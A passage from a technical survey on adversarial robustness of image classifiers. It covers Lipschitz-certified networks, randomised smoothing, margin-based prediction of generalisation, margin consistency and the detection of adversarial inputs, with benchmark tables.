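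Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion weights. Their optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every update, which avoids the computation needed to rebuild the matrix from θ. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some of a layer's values by one position. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign.

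### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the l2 certified accuracy (%) of leading one-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. AOL (2022) favours large radii, and BRONet (2025) is the strongest recent competitor to LipNeXt in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

| Network | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
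| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Training with generated images raised the smaller LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 11.6 points. It led BRONet by only 0.4 points when both used generated images. As with adversarial training, data had a much larger effect than the choice among good methods.

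On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet, trained with generated images, reached 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the weights. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million weights, though the difference in size may explain much of that improvement.

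Hu and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack, so the comparison has to use other networks. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at 108/255 (about 0.42) is 55.8%. In Croce and Hein's tests, an adversarially trained network kept 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger l2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy at 0.42 should be at least as high, which makes the gap at least 11.9 points. That network is several years older than the certified one and was trained without generated images, so a comparison with equal data would probably show a wider gap.

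For ImageNet, we can convert the l2 certificate to l-infinity. A change of l-infinity size s has an l2 size of at most s√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388, so an l2 radius of 1 covers l-infinity changes up to 0.66/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that l-infinity size is at least 22.4%. The adversarially trained transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept 72.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with larger changes, up to 1/255. The comparison favours the transformer, which was trained for l-infinity, but a gap of 50 points is too large to dismiss. We cannot simply certify the transformer, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

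Guaranteeing the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark's l-infinity budget of 8/255 through the same conversion would require an l2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in the table.

Certified training lowers clean accuracy, partly because any robust classifier must keep its boundary away from the data, which is hard when images of different classes are close together. A certified network must also keep its boundary farther away than the guaranteed radius, because its bound is loose. For the small MNIST network, the median ratio of DeepFool's distance to the certified radius was 1.72. If the true distance were larger than the certified radius by the same factor, a guarantee of 0.5 would need a boundary 0.86 away. The limit on the slope also applies everywhere, including places with no data. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy was 57.0% when it was trained for a radius of 36/255 but 41.0% when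 it was trained for a radius of 1.

A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Power iteration, a common way to find a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws made a model appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. They also caution that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its guarantee depend on the computer's arithmetic.

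### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative doesn't need the network's Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most common labels. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the vote keeps the same winner for every l2 change smaller than

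(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is again a margin divided by a slope, since the noise limits how fast Φ⁻¹ of each label's probability can change to 1/σ per unit of distance. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network. In practice, one estimates the probabilities from thousands or tens of thousands of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually kept below 0.1%.

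More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify. Diffusion-denoised smoothing therefore removes most of the noise with an image-generating model, so that an ordinary trained classifier can classify the result. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as the noise grows. They improved certified accuracy by training the classifier on the noise that caused the most harmful errors.

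## What else can the estimated distance reveal about a network?

In theory, wide margins should also improve a classifier's accuracy on new data, but the experiments of Elsayed and colleagues could not isolate this effect. A more direct test is to measure the distances in many trained networks and check whether they predict accuracy on unseen images.

### Predicting accuracy on new data

The generalisation gap is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on test data. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues tried to predict this gap from distances measured on the training images. For every correctly classified image, they computed the linearised l2 distance to the boundary with the highest-scoring rival class, at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers.

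A hidden-layer distance depends on the scale of the layer's values, so they divided it by a measure of that scale:

normalised distance = linearised distance / √(sum of the variances of the layer's values)

In the earlier example with a single hidden value, three versions of a network had the same boundary but hidden distances of 1, 10 and 2. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the hidden values have standard deviations of 2, 20 and 4, so the normalised distance is 0.5 in all three.

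Jiang and colleagues summarised the distances at each layer with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark how far the distances spread beyond the quartiles. Four layers give 20 numbers per network. They then used linear regression to predict the gap from the logarithms of these numbers.

The experiment used 756 networks from three families, with the width, weight decay, data augmentation and other settings varied to produce a wide range of gaps. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, corrected for the number of inputs.

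| Inputs to the regression | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Without normalisation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Best single layer only | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Value of Elsayed and colleagues' loss at each layer | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Input margin estimated from the Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

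With the full method, a regression fitted to nine tenths of the networks still explained 90%, 81% and 96% of the variation in the gap among the rest. The methods in the last two rows did worse on unseen networks than guessing the average gap.

This test was easier than it looks because Jiang and colleagues trained each combination of settings two or three times, so many of the test networks probably had a near-copy among those used to fit the formula. They also fitted new coefficients for each family, so the results don't show that one formula works for all networks.

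In their plots, the input margin seems to behave differently from the hidden distances. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks they compared, the one with 85.1% test accuracy had larger distances at the hidden layers than the one with 55.2%, but slightly smaller distances at the input.

### Why the plain input margin predicts poorly

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) tested whether networks with larger average distances to the decision boundary also have higher test accuracy. They used 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition, divided into eight groups, each trained on one dataset with varied settings. For each network, they averaged the distances of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then compared the networks' ranking by average distance with their ranking by test accuracy, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the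 share of network pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

The plain input margin had an average correlation of 0.24, which means it ordered about 62% of pairs correctly. The correlation was negative in two groups.

Mouton and colleagues' explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction where real images hardly vary. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are black in every training image. A network may be very sensitive to those pixels, which makes its input margin small, but this does not reduce its accuracy on test images, because their borders are black too.

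They therefore searched for the boundary only along the first few principal components of the training data, the directions in which the images vary most. An automatic rule chose between three and eight components for each dataset. The linearised distance becomes

constrained distance = logit margin / l2 norm of the part of its gradient that lies along these components

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the data vary mainly in the first. Two linear classifiers both have a logit margin of 10, with gradients (1, 10) and (4, 3). The input margin is about 1 for the first classifier and 2 for the second. Along the first coordinate alone, the distance to the boundary is 10 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the first classifier's prediction stays the same under far more of the variation that new data will contain.

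To improve on this one-step estimate, Mouton and colleagues used a modified DeepFool that takes a quarter of each step, stays within the chosen components and keeps pixel values within their normal range. The table gives the rank correlations with test accuracy. "BN" stands for batch normalisation, and the hidden-layer distances use a normalisation like that of Jiang and colleagues.

| Networks | Constrained | Plain input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
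|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Network in Network, house numbers | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, with BN | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, without BN | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Network in Network, flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Network in Network, pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
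| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The restriction raised the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.66, which means that the share of pairs ranked in the right order rose from 62% to 83%. The constrained distance also did better than hidden-layer distances in six of the eight groups. On the four groups that the competition had held back for its final test, it scored 27.0 on the official measure, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry. Mouton and colleagues had not used those four groups to develop the method.

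On the CIFAR-10 VGG networks, the correlation fell steadily and became negative as the search moved to later components, which supports their explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* reports the same strong decline. The distances also shrank quickly, and Mouton and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples partly exploit nearby boundaries along components 100 to 1,000.

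The method can rank shallow and deep networks wrongly against each other, because the relationship between distance and accuracy differs between them. It also did poorly on the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, where using more components helped but the correlation never rose above 0.4.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) takes the directions from the network rather than from the data. It measures how far an image can move in a given direction before its label changes, so the input margin is the smallest of these distances. In a small MNIST network, training raised the average distance from about 7 after one epoch to 11.5 after 50. The distances grew in directions the network was insensitive to and shrank in the few it was sensitive to. A network can therefore become stable in most directions while its nearest boundary moves closer. *Neural Expansion* also reports a correlation of 0.99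 between these distances and test accuracy over ten epochs, but this is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

### Margin consistency

Within a single network, the distance can identify individual predictions that a small change would overturn. Running an attack on every incoming image is slow. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked whether the logit margin could replace the attack, since it needs only one forward pass. (The true class of a new image is unknown, so they use the gap between the two highest scores.)

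They call a network margin-consistent if the two margins always rank images in the same order:

input margin of x₁ ≤ input margin of x₂ exactly when logit margin of x₁ ≤ logit margin of x₂

Inflated scores don't change how the images rank by logit margin, because they multiply every image's logit margin by the same factor. The input margin equals the logit margin divided by the average rate at which the logit margin falls along the shortest path to the boundary. Ranking the images by input margin therefore gives the same order if that rate is the same for all images.

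Ngnawé and colleagues prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting fragile predictions from the logit margin. If a network has it, then for every budget ε some cut-off on the logit margin separates the images within ε of the boundary from the rest. If it does not, some image has a smaller input margin than another but a larger logit margin. Suppose the first image has an input margin of 4/255 and a logit margin of 3, while the second has 10/255 and 2. At a budget of 8/255 only the first is fragile, but any cut-off that flags it also flags the second.

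They tested 32 robustly trained networks, most of them from RobustBench. They used FAB to estimate the l-infinity distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the boundary, then checked how well the logit margin identified the fragile images, those within 8/255 of the boundary. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is the share of robust images wrongly flagged as fragile when the cut-off catches 95% of fragile ones.

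| Networks | Rank correlation | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93 to 98 | 13 to 33 |
| 13 networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94 to 98 | 12 to 30 |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67 | 83 |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83 | 83 |

The logit margin works well as a warning for 30 of the 32 networks, though it cannot replace a measured distance. It fails for the two networks trained specifically to enlarge the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues do not explain why. Training at boundary points may move the boundary without raising the logit margin in proportion, so that the rate at which the logit margin falls toward the boundary differs more between images. Low robustness does not explain the failures, since the DyART network, one of the two, was the third most robust overall, while a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19.0% had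 a correlation of 0.83.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure consistency either, because it limits only how large the logit margin can be at a given distance. If the margin can grow by at most 1 per unit of distance, an image at distance 1 could have a logit margin of 0.9 while an image at distance 2 has a margin of 0.5.

Ngnawé and colleagues propose a condition for margin consistency on the feature map, the part of the network before its last layer. Because the last layer is linear, the distance to the boundary in feature space is the logit margin divided by the norm of the difference between two classes' weight vectors. If these differences all have the same norm, the logit margin is proportional to this distance. Margin consistency then follows if the feature map also multiplies distances by a constant factor, at least perpendicular to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found that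 input margins correlated with distances in feature space, and that those distances correlated with logit margins. This supports the condition but does not prove that it is the reason for the consistency.

For the two failures, MMA and DyART, a small network was trained to predict the input margin from the features, using FAB's distances for 5,000 training images. This raised the rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART. False alarms fell to 51% and 33%, respectively. The features therefore contain information about the distance that the logit margin does not capture.

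Before relying on the logit margin, one still has to check that the network is margin-consistent by attacking a sample of images. The check covers only images like those in the sample. A fragile prediction may also well be correct. In ordinary networks, nearly every image is fragile at the usual budgets, so there are few robust images to separate from fragile ones. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours and reported a rank correlation of 0.64 on validation data. They describe this as agreement between the feature space and the logits, so it does not establish that the logit margin tracks the input margin.

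### Detecting adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are close to the decision boundary. The original image has a different label and lies within the attack's budget, so the altered image's input margin is no larger than that budget. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* to reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them.

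Their central result starts from the l2 Lipschitz constant L used for certificates. Let q be the gap between the two highest scores, x a clean image and x + δ an altered version with a different label. Then

q(x) + q(x + δ) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

The clean image's class leads the new class by at least q(x) before the change and trails it by at least q(x + δ) afterward. The difference between the two classes' scores must therefore change by at least q(x) + q(x + δ), and the Lipschitz constant L limits this change to √2 × L × the budget. With L = 4, a budget of 0.5 and a clean margin of 2, the misclassified image can have a margin of at most 0.83.

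A second theorem concerns the nearby point where the logit margin reaches a peak. An adversarial input must lie at least this far from its peak:

(margin at the peak + clean margin) / (√2 · L) − ‖δ‖

Because the defender doesn't know the clean margin, the safe choice is to set it to zero in the first inequality and reject every input whose logit margin is at most √2·L·ε. This rule catches every attack within the budget ε, but it is essentially the same as rejecting every input whose certified radius is at most ε. On SortNet, a one-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, the rule rejected 31.5% of clean images at ε = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues report 59.0% for a detector based on SortNet's own certified radii. Since the two rules agree when the radii come from the same formula, the lower rejection rate probably comes from how each radius was computed.

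For ordinary networks, a global L is too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local slope. Their simpler detector attacks the incoming image z with ten gradient steps inside the budget and reaches a point z′. Let q now be the score of z's predicted class minus the highest other score. The detector computes

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

and rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ into this test leaves q(z′) ≤ 0. In effect, the detector rejects an image whenever its own short attack succeeds in changing the label. A second detector adds the distance to the peak, which it finds by following the gradient of the logit margin upwards.

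The second detector caught at least 99% of standard attacks in every case below. The table shows the percentage of clean images it also rejected.

| l2 budget | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 with adversarial training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.9 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 75.8 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 32.2 | 32.8 | 15.4 |

These false alarms occur because a detector that relies on distance to the boundary can't distinguish an adversarial image from a clean one at the same distance. It is therefore practical only when few clean images lie close to the boundary. Adversarial training helps by moving the boundary away from clean images, but this also means that the detector works best on a network that is already robust. Detection therefore reduces the need for a robust network less than one might expect.

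Zhang and colleagues also report that L′ was large enough in 62% to 80% of successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network for their theorems to guarantee rejection by the second detector. But checking this condition requires the original clean image, so a defender can't confirm the guarantee for a new input.

They then tested an attacker who knows the detector and looks for the wrong label with the largest possible logit margin. On CIFAR-10, no attack got past either detector. On ImageNet, the attacker fooled the classifier and escaped detection on at most 2.8% of images with the simpler detector and 0.9% with the second. The guarantees weakened much more. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the second detector's guaranteed share fell from 75.0% to 8.5%. Taking the largest of several slope estimates raised it to 77.5%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 7 percentage points in the tests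 with standard attacks.

The simpler detector depends on a ten-step attack, so an attacker who looks for adversarial images on which those ten steps fail, for example where the gradients are misleading, might be more dangerous than this one. Seeking a large logit margin makes failure more likely but doesn't target it directly, and Zhang and colleagues did not report testing an attack that does.
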